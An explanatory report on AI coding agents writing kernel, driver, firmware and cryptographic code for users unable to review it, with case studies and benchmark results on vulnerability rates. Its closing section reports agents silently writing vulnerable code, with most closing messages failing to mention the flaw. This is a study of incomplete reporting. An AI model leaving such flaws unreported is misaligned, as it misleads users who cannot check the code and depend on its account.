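# Low-level code written by AI for users who cannot review it

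## What is low-level code, and what does expert review do for it?

Low-level code is software that controls a computer's hardware directly or provides protections that every other program on the machine relies on. It includes the core of an operating system, programs that operate individual devices, the software inside appliances, and code that encrypts data. Specialists normally write it and other specialists check it, because a small mistake can stop a whole machine or expose everything on it, sometimes with no visible sign. AI coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) now produce such code on request, even for people who cannot write or judge it themselves. How much these people lose by going without expert review depends on what a reviewer would have done for them.

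A home Wi-Fi router contains every kind of low-level code. It is a small computer with a processor, memory, a radio, sockets and status lights. Many models run Linux, an open-source operating system.

### Four kinds of code in one router

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, devices and permissions, and it runs with full privileges, so no other program on the router can override it. The page where the owner changes the Wi-Fi password comes from an ordinary program, which must send every packet through the kernel. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel is meant to share the hardware fairly among several users and keep their files, memory and communications separate.

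A driver is the code, usually inside the kernel, that operates one kind of hardware device. The router has one for the radio, others for the network sockets, and one for the lights. A fault in a driver is worse than a fault in an application, and Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains why for Windows. Each application has its own private memory, and if it crashes, the rest of the system keeps running. All kernel-mode code shares a single memory space, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can damage the operating system's data or another driver's. A driver that crashes takes down the whole system. Linux drivers inside the kernel share memory in the same way. A mistake in the code for a status light can therefore stop the router or give an attacker access to the traffic of every phone in the house.

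Firmware is software that sits in a device and runs its hardware directly. Most of the definitions in *firmware*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe programs in read-only memory that cannot be altered while they run. A router's firmware usually packages the kernel, drivers and cryptographic code together, so the categories overlap. Firmware differs from other software mainly in how mistakes are fixed. The manufacturer has to issue a new version, which the owner often has to install, and manufacturers eventually stop issuing updates. In *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025), the FBI warned that routers from 2010 or earlier probably get no more updates, and that criminals were breaking into such devices and using them as relays to hide their own location. Its main advice was to buy a newer router. Someone who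 has an agent write firmware for a device takes the manufacturer's place and is solely responsible for issuing fixes.

Cryptographic code encrypts, signs, authenticates or generates keys, or calls a library to do so. In the router, it scrambles the Wi-Fi traffic so the neighbours cannot read it. When this code is broken, it still appears to work, because pages load and the router and the connected device can unscramble each other's data.

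A single repeated number is enough to cause this. Many ciphers take a secret key and a nonce, a number that must be used only once with that key, and compute from them a long stream of unpredictable bits, *s*. They combine the stream with the message *m* by an operation written ⊕, which cancels itself when applied twice. The encrypted message is *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*. If two messages go out under the same key and the same nonce, the stream is the same for both, and an eavesdropper can compute

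*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The secret stream cancels out, so anyone who can guess one message can work out the other. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) explain in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* that with AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, a repeated nonce also lets an attacker recover the key that authenticates messages and then forge new ones. The programming tools they describe check that a nonce has the right length but cannot check whether the program has used it before.

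In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could force this error on Wi-Fi networks protected by WPA2, then the usual standard. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptographer's post on Cryptography Engineering, explains how the flaw works. A phone joining a router exchanges four messages with it. When the phone receives the third, it installs the encryption key and sets to zero the packet counter it uses to build nonces. If the router gets no acknowledgement, it sends the third message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and sets the counter back to zero, so the nonces repeat.

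### Faults, and the methods for finding them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of the household's traffic. Many of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* are wider and include weaknesses that could be triggered by accident. The choice of definition affects how many vulnerabilities people count. Under the threat model in the Linux kernel documentation, a bug is a vulnerability only if it breaks one of the kernel's guaranteed protections, and many crashes and small leaks are ordinary bugs.

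The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by MITRE, is the standard catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness, and researchers use its numbers to report what they find. One weakness that recurs in kernels and drivers is the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when the memory may already hold something else. *CWE-416*, the entry for this error, lists the possible results as corrupted data, a crash, leaked secrets, or an attacker running their own code. It marks the error as often prevalent in C and C++, and C is the main language of the Linux kernel.

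*Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four such errors in Linux drivers for status lights. An automatic rewriting rule converted seven of these drivers to a newer function that cleans up by itself when its device is removed. Four of the seven had tied the light to the parent of the device the driver served. When the driver released the hardware, its memory was freed but the light's registration remained, pointing to the freed memory. The rule had matched the text of the code correctly, and compiling the drivers could not expose the errors, which stayed in the official kernel for more than four years.

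A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or similar effects rather than through the program's output. Suppose the router checks a password character by character and stops at the first wrong one. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, and a patient attacker can measure the difference.

Engineers have several ways to look for faults without having a person read the code. A functional test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks for the intended behaviour, such as a phone connecting or a light blinking. It covers only those inputs. Researchers who also run security tests use the term "functionality-security gap" for the share of generated programs that pass the functional tests but fail the security tests. Static analysis automatically inspects code for known bad patterns without running it, so it depends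 heavily on which patterns its makers included. Elsayed and colleagues ran CodeQL, a general-purpose static analyser, on encryption programs written by three older models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder). It raised two alarms, both false. Using rules they had written for cryptographic mistakes, the researchers found real faults in more than half of the programs that compiled.

The strongest check is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and people can use it for testing as well as proof. The trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted, such as the hardware model, the compiler and the proof checker. One could specify that a status light is on exactly when the radio is sending, and prove it for every possible sequence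 of events. The proof would not address whether someone across the street could tell from the blinking light when the family is online, unless the specification covered that too.

### The jobs inside a review

Linux developers review one another's work in public, so the kernel project is a convenient place to see what review involves. In January 2026, in a thread on the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* (2026), Dan Carpenter proposed reminding contributors that every kernel patch needs careful review from multiple people, and advising those who lack the expertise to consider asking for help. Such a review does at least five jobs. Reviewers check that the request was right, find errors, and judge unstated assumptions about hardware and attackers. Review also makes someone responsible for the result and leaves someone able to repair the code later. A substitute for the expert could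 do some of these jobs well without doing the others.

Expert review can catch problems in the request itself. Suppose the owner of a router asks an agent for a driver that makes a USB stick plugged into the router available to everyone at home. An expert would ask whether guests on the Wi-Fi should see the files too, and would probably point out that Linux already has drivers for USB sticks, so an ordinary file-sharing program outside the kernel would do the job with less risk. Inspecting the finished driver will not reveal either issue, since the driver may do exactly what the owner asked for.

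By review, most people mean finding errors, which requires knowing more than the text of the program. Vanhoef found the Wi-Fi flaw while checking code from another operating system, OpenBSD, for a different paper. He noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. The line itself was unremarkable, and to see the danger he had to know that a router may resend its third message and that installing a key resets the counter.

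Assumptions are harder to check, because the code seldom records them. The Linux kernel assumes that hardware follows its specifications, including the range of values a device may report. Under the threat model in the kernel documentation, a bug that appears only when a fake USB device reports impossible values is therefore an ordinary bug rather than a security bug, unless the driver's documentation promises protection against hostile inputs. That assumption is sensible for a server in a locked room but much less so for a café router with a USB socket that customers can reach, so a reviewer has to know which of the two the driver is for. The Wi-Fi flaw also involved an unchecked assumption. A 2005 proof had established that the four-message exchange produces a secret key, and other proofs had established that the encryption is secure provided no nonce repeats. According to Cryptography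 Engineering, apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two parts worked together.

Responsibility is partly a legal matter. Every contribution to Linux carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which the contributor certifies the right to submit it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line. A human must review all the AI-generated code, sign, and take full responsibility. A signature would be worth little if the signer did not understand the code. A companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, whatever tool produced it. If they cannot, they should not submit it, and maintainers may reject it without reading it in detail.

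Low-level code also needs maintenance after it is written. Drivers call functions in the rest of the kernel, and the kernel's developers do not keep those functions stable. Yang and colleagues counted 19 such functions in the median driver file. Before removing an old function, the developers typically convert the drivers in the official kernel, which now number about 15,100 files. Anyone with a driver outside the official kernel has to update it themselves. A driver inside it still needs a maintainer, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* says maintainers should act promptly when work arrives, though that may be one patch a month. A 2023 draft of the page, posted on the Linux kernel mailing list, said that companies were to address all issues, with no end-of-life date, while volunteers might be unable to solve every problem for lack of documentation. A router's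 owner with an AI-written driver has to do the maintainer's work, usually with less knowledge than those volunteers. The owner can ask an agent to repair the driver, but someone still has to check the repair.

### The agent and its user

A coding agent is a language model connected to a file editor, a compiler and a way of running commands. The compiler translates source text into machine instructions and rejects text that breaks the rules of the language. The agent writes a first version, compiles it and uses any error messages to revise it. Once the code compiles, the agent runs whatever tests there are and keeps revising until they pass or its budget runs out. *AI Coding Assistants* gives a similar procedure for fixing bugs. The agent tries to build a small demonstration that makes the bug appear, then writes a fix, builds it and tries it against the demonstration, dropping any fix that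 fails. It must also state plainly what it could not build or test.

This loop is good at removing mistakes that produce an error message or a failed test. But the faulty light drivers compiled, and a program that repeats its nonces still encrypts and decrypts without errors. The agent also cannot run a driver on the hardware unless somebody has connected the radio or light.

How much this matters depends on the user's expertise. An expert, such as a kernel developer, can do all five of the reviewer's jobs and uses the agent to save time. A programmer from another field, such as a web developer, can read much of the code, write sensible functional tests and notice carelessness, but is unlikely to know how long the memory behind a status light lasts or that a router may repeat a message. A non-programmer can see that the light blinks and the phone connects. Non-programmers also know what they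 want the device for, often better than an expert would, so they can catch some wrong requests, but not those whose consequences lie inside the machine.

The kernel project's rules keep code out of the official kernel if its submitter does not understand it, but they do not stop anyone from loading a driver on their own router. The threat model refers people to "the relevant vendor" for bugs in modules from outside the official kernel. If an agent wrote the driver for a home user, the closest equivalent to a vendor is the user who asked for it.

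## Are people without the expertise already doing this?

Programmers with no kernel experience have been using AI agents to write kernel code since at least 2025, and some of that code runs on real hardware. Nearly everyone who has published an account of this can program. Someone who can't would have less reason to release the code or describe it on a developers' mailing list, so the published cases are probably a poor guide to how many non-programmers are doing the same.

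In June 2025, Sasha Levin, an experienced kernel developer, told a conference that language models excelled at small, well-defined tasks but could not be asked to write a new device driver (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). As an example of a suitable task, he showed a patch in Linux 6.15 for which a model had written both the code and the description. The patch moved a lookup table to a different set of functions. These functions take the table's size as an exponent of two, so the model correctly changed 128 to 7 (2⁷ = 128). It also removed an operation that was no longer needed. Levin reviewed and tested the patch before submitting it.

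Levin also complained that models made up kernel functions. An agent that compiles its own work gets an error message when it calls one, which may be one reason the assessment went out of date so quickly. Even then, some kernel developers were using models for work outside their own expertise. The team that assigns identification numbers to Linux vulnerabilities wanted its scripts in Rust, a language its members did not know well, and had models rewrite them, though those scripts run outside the kernel.

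### A file system for OpenBSD

About two months after Corbet reported Levin's talk, Thomas de Grivel was using an agent to write kernel code. De Grivel wanted OpenBSD, a security-focused open-source operating system, to read and write disks in ext4, a format common on Linux. This requires a file system, the part of the kernel that tracks which pieces of a disk belong to which file. A faulty file system can lose or corrupt everything on the disk.

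In *Started working on OpenBSD ext4fs implementation* (2025), a blog post of 1 September, de Grivel described being "completely new to Kernel side development". With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searching OpenBSD's source for him, he had got as far as attaching an ext4 disk and reading its size and free space. By late October the code could also look up the disk's top-level directory, but the kernel was panicking, meaning it hit an error it could not recover from and stopped the machine. In *OpenBSD ext4fs update* (2025), de Grivel wrote that he did not really know what to do about the panics and asked readers for help.

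He added to the same post in March 2026. On 11 March the driver could read quickly but write only slowly, and two days later he reported full read and write access. He called the code "pure AI" and said it came from ChatGPT and Claude Code, but didn't give the model versions. His part was to review the code, build the kernel, reboot and test. He wrote that he still lacked knowledge of OpenBSD's internals but had "managed to push features through anyway".

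De Grivel was new to kernels, but he develops a programming language, KC3, which de Grivel (2025) describes as building on C and able to convert its functions to C. Since OpenBSD's kernel is also mostly in C, he could read what the agents produced and had a fair chance of noticing ordinary mistakes. By his account, most of the agents' code came from OpenBSD's existing driver for ext2, an older relative of ext4, so experts had already settled much of the design.

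On 17 March he sent the driver to OpenBSD's developers. He told them that it passed e2fsck, the standard checking program for such disks. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) repeats the claim and attributes it to him. e2fsck checks whether the disk's records agree with one another. It can't detect whether the disk holds what the user meant to save, so a pass proves little about the driver.

The driver also had no journaling. A file system with a journal records each change in a log before making it, so that after a power cut it can finish or discard the change. De Grivel had wanted ext4 partly for this feature, because OpenBSD took hours to check his large disks. He later added code that reads the journal on a disk Linux had left unclean and completes the changes recorded there, but he held it back for another round of review. Full journaling would also require the driver to log its own changes.

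OpenBSD refused the driver over copyright. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, argued that the law did not recognise the person directing an AI as the author of its output, so nobody could grant OpenBSD the permission it needed to redistribute the code. He put the chance of accepting it at zero. In LWN's account of the discussion, no developer reports either finding a fault in the driver or checking it and finding it sound. On 23 March de Grivel announced that he would remove all the AI-generated code and keep only what he had written himself.

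LWN also asked who will maintain such code when its "author" neither understands it nor has any personal investment in it, a problem that would remain even if the law were clear. Tyler Anderson, a participant in the discussion, added that AI tools were unlikely to get cheaper as projects came to depend on them. De Grivel would presumably have needed the agents again for any repair involving OpenBSD's internals.

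### A Wi-Fi driver for FreeBSD

Vladimir Varankin wanted to run FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, on a 2016 MacBook Pro, but FreeBSD had no working driver for the laptop's Broadcom Wi-Fi chip. The usual workaround is to run a small Linux system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and let Linux handle the Wi-Fi. In *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD*, sk reports that Varankin instead had AI agents write a driver, and wrote none of the code by hand.

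The first attempt failed. Varankin asked Claude to adapt the existing Linux driver using LinuxKPI, a compatibility layer that lets Linux drivers run on FreeBSD. The layer lacked features the driver needed, and the system panicked constantly.

For the second attempt, Varankin first asked an agent called Pi for an 11-chapter specification of how the chip works. Other models checked the chapters against the source of the Linux driver. An agent then began a new driver, this time without the compatibility layer. It wrote code, compiled it and tested it in a virtual machine, which could reboot within seconds of a crash without affecting his own computer. The agents also had to record each major decision in a file so that later sessions would keep to it.

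This driver could find networks and connect to them using WPA2. It was still unstable. On 10 March 2026 Varankin (2026), in *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, told a FreeBSD mailing list that he was not proposing the code for inclusion in FreeBSD, and pointed readers to a list of known issues that he was still working through with the agents. Nor did he think that current AI could "vibe-code something reliable in one go". (To vibe-code is to have an AI write a program while paying little attention to the code itself.)

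The best clue to how much Varankin knew about drivers is his reason for using Zig, a newer alternative to C, for nearly 5% of the driver. He was more comfortable with the checks that Zig's compiler makes and hoped that using it would help him understand code that AI had mostly written. This suggests he was a capable programmer from outside the field, though his messages do not describe his background. Zig fitted badly with the kernel's build tools, and by the end of March he had dropped it, leaving the driver entirely in C, which he found harder to follow.

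By then Varankin had taken up a request from the list for a version that would run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer with a related chip. On 28 March he reported that, after he patched the kernel, this version had joined his home network and sent traffic to the internet. He called the code "a mess" and planned to fix a list of remaining problems, then have the AI agents do a deep code review.

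The replies were friendly. Chadd (2026), a FreeBSD developer, called the work "pretty neat" and encouraged Varankin to clean it up and get it running on more machines. He also suggested comparing the Linux and FreeBSD versions to find changes that could become mechanical conversion rules. Such rules can introduce new errors, as Yang and colleagues found with the Linux drivers for status lights. Neither Chadd nor Bjoern Zeeb, who works on FreeBSD's wireless drivers, said he had reviewed the code for faults.

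Zeeb's reply shows why people turn to agents for this. Zeeb (2026) wrote in *porting bwfm from N/OBSD* that at least three or four people had started to adapt OpenBSD's driver for these chips over the years, and that all of them had gone silent. FreeBSD's own version compiled and could load the chip's firmware, but FreeBSD's *LinuxKPI 802.11 and Native Wireless Update* listed a compatibility component as still missing. Zeeb had other drivers to finish first. An owner of one of these laptops therefore had no finished expert-written driver to use instead of Varankin's, and the practical alternative was the Linux virtual machine.

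### Newcomers and experts in autumn 2026

A contributor to *Raspberry pi 5 status*, a thread on the FreeBSD forums, comes closer to the user who cannot review the code. In October 2026 or soon after, this contributor, "new to FreeBSD", used ChatGPT and "many hours of trial and error" to repair an experimental driver for the Raspberry Pi 5's network port. The driver's author had warned that it was alpha quality and asked people not to use it in production.

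ChatGPT changed two things in the driver. The driver was looking for the network hardware under a name this machine did not use, so ChatGPT added a second name to try. The driver also contained a function for collecting incoming packets but never scheduled it to run, so the hardware counted packets arriving while the operating system received none. After the changes, the machine could reach others on the network. The driver's author had suspected a fault in about the same place when another user described similar symptoms.

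The newcomer posted ChatGPT's summary of the work for others to follow. The summary includes a warning that the second name is generic, so anyone with different hardware should first confirm that the device matches. The advice is sensible, but a reader with no more experience than the newcomer would have trouble acting on it.

Experts used agents for much larger jobs that autumn. In October, Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, published a new Linux-compatible kernel called Ginux. AI did almost all the coding and the project took 11 days, according to TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026). The kernel has about 139,000 lines and can start Rocky Linux 10, a full operating system, according to 虎嗅网's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026). The model cost about $8,000 to use. The limit Levin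 described in 2025 no longer applied. But Kurtzer chose the architecture, set a long series of tests that the code had to pass, and interpreted the failures. He said vibe-coding without such guidance would not have worked.

Christian Schaller also had expertise to draw on, as a director of software engineering at Red Hat, a large Linux company, and a long-time kernel developer (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Red Hat Engineering Director Uses AI to Tackle Linux’s Undocumented Driver Problem*). *Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware* (Schaller, 2026) describes how Schaller bought a scanner for old family negatives, believing Linux supported it, and then used AI to work out how to operate it. For firmware, *The Tireless Intern* (O'Flynn, 2026) shows readers of an electronics magazine how agents can write and test code for small devices.

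Users don't need to be able to review code to test its visible result, and an agent can run such a test alone. *An AI agent now checks its own driver code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Justin Schroeder let an agent rewrite graphics driver code on an old MacBook and check the screen through the laptop's webcam, using a mirror. The webcam can show that the picture is right, but not whether the code has a memory bug such as a use-after-free.

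The only harm anyone described in these cases was crashes during development. This is weak evidence of safety, because the developers were mostly reporting on their own recent work, usually on their own machines, and could easily have missed faults with no visible symptoms. None of the cases centres on cryptographic code.

### AI-written code in commercial devices

Surveys suggest that AI-written code is already common in embedded systems, the computers built into products such as cars and medical devices. In December 2025, RunSafe Security published a survey of more than 200 professionals in the US, UK and Germany who work on such systems for critical infrastructure. Of these, 80.5% were using AI tools in development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production.

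RunSafe sells protection for embedded software, so it benefits if customers believe risky code is widespread. The production figure also includes people who had deployed AI-written code only in limited cases, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. Nearly half the respondents were using it across multiple systems. A third of the organisations had suffered a cyber incident involving embedded software in the past year, but the survey did not attribute these incidents to AI.

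Black Duck, which also sells software security products, surveyed more than 750 developers in 2025 and reported that 89% of embedded teams used AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations prohibited them, and three quarters of those admitted that their developers used them anyway. In these organisations, roughly 19% of all those surveyed, a reviewer may not know which code came from an AI. Electronic Design, a trade magazine that sells no such products, reported a much lower figure in *Engineer Feedback on Careers and AI*, where about 39% of the readers who responded used AI assistants. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so the true share could lie anywhere in a wide range.

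All these respondents work in the industry, so the figures are weak evidence about home users. They also do not show that professionals understand everything they ship. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (October 2026) reported on a survey about large, complex programs, commissioned by Undo, which sells debugging tools. The survey found that AI had sped up the writing of code and that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Even so, Help Net Security reported that 96% of respondents to RunSafe's survey were confident that their existing tools would let them find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code.

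## How often is AI-written code vulnerable, and does C fare worse?

On short exercises, AI models released in 2026 left a security flaw in roughly 4% to 30% of the programs that worked. On tasks built from vulnerabilities in real software, the rate for some of the best agents was about 70%. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, and neither figure measures how much everyday AI-written code is unsafe. C, the main language of kernels and firmware, did worst of five languages in the largest comparison, but memory errors, C's best-known weakness, had little to do with that result.

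### Working programs and secure programs

The largest recent study, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), covers 380,800 programs written by 32 models from seven developers. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 short tasks in CWEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that covers 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task gives the model the start of a function and a description of what it should do, without mentioning security. One set of tests checks whether the finished function works, and another runs it on an input crafted to trigger one particular weakness.

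Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task, of which *p* work and *b* both work and pass the security test. If someone picks *k* of the programs at random, the chance that at least one of them works is

func@*k* = 1 − (*n* − *p* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*),

where (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that every pick is a program that doesn't work. The formula for func-sec@*k*, the chance of getting at least one program that is both working and secure, has *b* in place of *p*. The researchers average both over all the tasks. The functionality-security gap is func@*k* minus func-sec@*k*. With a single attempt, it is simply the share of programs that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate, (*p* − *b*)/*p*, is the share of working programs that are insecure.

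For example, a model writes ten versions of a function that copies a device's name into memory. Eight handle ordinary names correctly, and six of those eight also safely handle a name too long for the space set aside. Then func@1 is 0.8, func-sec@1 is 0.6 and the gap is 0.2. The conditional vulnerability rate is 2/8, or 25%. With two attempts, func@2 is 1 − 1/45 ≈ 0.98 and func-sec@2 is 1 − 6/45 ≈ 0.87, so the gap falls to about 0.11. But the second attempt helps only someone who can tell which of the two programs is secure, so the one-attempt figures are the relevant ones for a user who can't review code.

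Among the developers' newest flagship models, the gap at one attempt ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini produced working programs 94% of the time, so about 30% of those programs were insecure. Every developer had narrowed the gap significantly at one attempt, at fifty, or at both since its earliest model in the study, but none had closed it. Google's gap at one attempt hardly changed because its models improved at writing working code about as fast as they improved at writing secure code. OpenAI's gap at one attempt fell from 0.30 with GPT-4o in 2024 to 0.13, but it had not improved since GPT-5 in 2025.

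A newer model can also make errors that an older one avoided. GPT-4o never produced an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of its data, on the tasks that test for it, but OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, up from almost zero in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an integer overflow, a number grows too large for the space that holds it, so a size or position can come out wrong. Both errors are typical of C code. Santos de Moura and colleagues caution that CWEval has only one or two tasks for some weaknesses, so these reversals may partly reflect the particular tasks. Choosing a cheaper model carries a similar risk. Where a developer's small and flagship models differed significantly, the small one had the wider gap in eight of nine comparisons.

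The study left out Anthropic's models. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write five programs for each of the same 119 tasks, without asking for secure code. Of these programs, 84.7% worked and 81.2% were both working and secure. Only about 4% of the working programs were insecure, by far the lowest share in these results. But CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data, which would inflate the newest models' scores.

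Al Mamun and Uddin also gave 48 of the tasks to the same model inside Claude Code, where it could run and correct its own programs. Its code worked 94.2% of the time, and was both working and secure 86.7% of the time. On six of the 48 tasks, it failed to write a secure program in any of five sessions.

### What makes C worse

C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate of the five languages in 27 of the 32 models. It still had the highest rate when Santos de Moura and colleagues compared only the 15 weaknesses that CWEval tests in every language. The C tasks devoted to memory safety, which the researchers scored separately, had the lowest rate of any group in every model, even though people usually blame C's problems on errors such as use-after-free, which come from managing memory by hand.

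C's high rate came largely from other work, such as handling file paths and inserting a user's text into a web page. Before inserting the text, a program must neutralise any characters that a browser would treat as instructions. Python and Go have existing functions that do this in one call, but in C the model had to write the function itself and often left the step out. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for these web-page tasks was insecure, while Google's small models had rates close to zero in Go and Python.

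The same habit can also produce insecure code in other languages. On tasks that load data from an untrusted source, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The Python tasks supplied an unsafe loading function and most programs used it, whereas the JavaScript loader is safe by default. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path the language or the prompt offers, whether or not it is secure.

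C's overall rate is a poor guide to the risk in kernel code because drivers do not build web pages. The good results on memory safety are also less reassuring than they look, because each CWEval task is a single function and gives the model nearly everything it needs to know. The errors in the Linux status-light drivers, by contrast, depended on when code elsewhere released the memory.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found a similar pattern in larger projects. Six leading agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that was both working and secure. They attribute this to the defences being checks within the code being written, such as whether an index is in range, which careful code includes anyway. The agents did worst where safety depended on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold, and almost never got those cases right.

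C had the highest success rate of the seven languages in this benchmark, at 30%, just ahead of Python, because nearly all the C tasks were about memory. C's rank therefore depends heavily on what the tasks ask for. On the same non-memory weaknesses, C seems to fare worse than other languages, mainly because it gives the model less ready-made protection.

### Why published rates differ so widely

GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely with the choice of tasks. The gap between the share of its solutions that worked and the share that were also secure was 0.13 on CWEval but 0.64 on the 450 tasks of Wu and colleagues. On those tasks, 89.1% of its solutions worked but only 24.7% were also secure, so about 72% of its working solutions were insecure.

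Wu and colleagues started from 150 vulnerabilities in real software, favouring those in large projects and those whose fixes changed many files and lines. For each one, they removed some of the surrounding code and asked the agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. Because a human programmer had already made a security mistake in every task, a high failure rate on these tasks does not imply a high rate elsewhere.

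The best-known early figure has the same limitation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses, and that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Because the study tested an early model in situations chosen to be dangerous, it is weak evidence about current models or ordinary requests.

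Rates also depend on what researchers count as a vulnerability. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, Tihanyi and colleagues applied formal verification to the FormAI dataset's 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62.07% of them vulnerable. This method searches for any input that leads to an error such as a bad memory access. It does not check whether an attacker could supply that input or gain anything by doing so. Under the Linux kernel's threat model, many such errors would be ordinary bugs. A figure like 62% therefore can't be compared with one based on successful attacks.

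The results also depend on how weaknesses are detected. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) used the CWE catalogue's entries for C and C++ to write 84 requests, each designed to give a model the chance to make a particular error. One asks for a program that takes a password, stores it in memory and clears the memory after use. Because nothing reads the cleared memory again, the compiler may remove the clearing step to save time, leaving the password in memory even though the source code looks right. Shahid and colleagues ran three static analysis tools on the programs that ten models wrote, and called the number of weaknesses concerning. The models were old (the best known are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and the reliability of the results depends on the accuracy of the tools.

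Static analysis misses real vulnerabilities and flags harmless code, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of how much code is vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an evaluation of Copilot's code in which CodeQL flagged the weakness under test in 18% of the programs, while people reading the same programs found it in 74%. CodeQL also missed the faults in the cryptographic programs of Elsayed and colleagues. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 120 pieces of code that another analyser, Semgrep, had flagged. They judged 11.4% truly vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless.

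Running an attack against the program largely avoids false alarms, because a successful attack shows that the weakness is there. But each attack tests for one weakness, so a program that passes may have others. The rates from CWEval and similar benchmarks are therefore best read as minimums.

Finally, some studies count broken code as secure. A function that does nothing will pass every security test. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) examined three methods for making models write safer code and found that 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs did not work. Asking for security can itself lead a model to write broken code. When Al Mamun and Uddin told Claude Code to make its programs secure as well as functional, the share that passed the security tests rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share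 that did both rose by only about one percentage point. In one of their examples, a smaller model's code guarded against malicious text in a web request so strictly that it rejected the ordinary list of languages a browser sends.

### Agents in real C and C++ projects

SecureVibeBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, is closer to kernel work. Its 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects, and all involve memory safety. For each task, the researchers traced a known vulnerability to the change that introduced it, restored the project to the version just before, and asked an agent to make the same change. The agent had to navigate projects that averaged about 555,000 lines and often had to edit several files.

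The best combination, the agent SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code on 46.7% of the tasks. On 23.8% of the tasks, the code worked and the researchers found no security problem, so about half of the working solutions contained a known or suspected flaw. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better, at least at producing working code.

Two benchmarks that contain no C show a similar gap. In BaxBench, models write complete web back ends, and Kadam reports that attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, with 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. When Kadam ran current agents on it in 2026, they wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

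The newest models in any of these studies are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested them and three slightly older models on 20 tasks in five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known memory error. Every project had two versions with the same tasks. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

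When the similar code was unsafe, the five agents' success rates fell by 25 to 49 percentage points; GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. Success meant only that the project compiled and that one known attack input no longer caused a crash, so code counted as a success could still be incorrect. Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to explain vulnerable code. In about three quarters of cases, the explanation was that the agent had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

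Agents based de Grivel's and Varankin's drivers on existing ones. If the results of Sun and colleagues carry over, the safety of such a driver depends a good deal on the code the agent reads first. A user who cannot review the new driver probably cannot review the old one either. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its closing message for only 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

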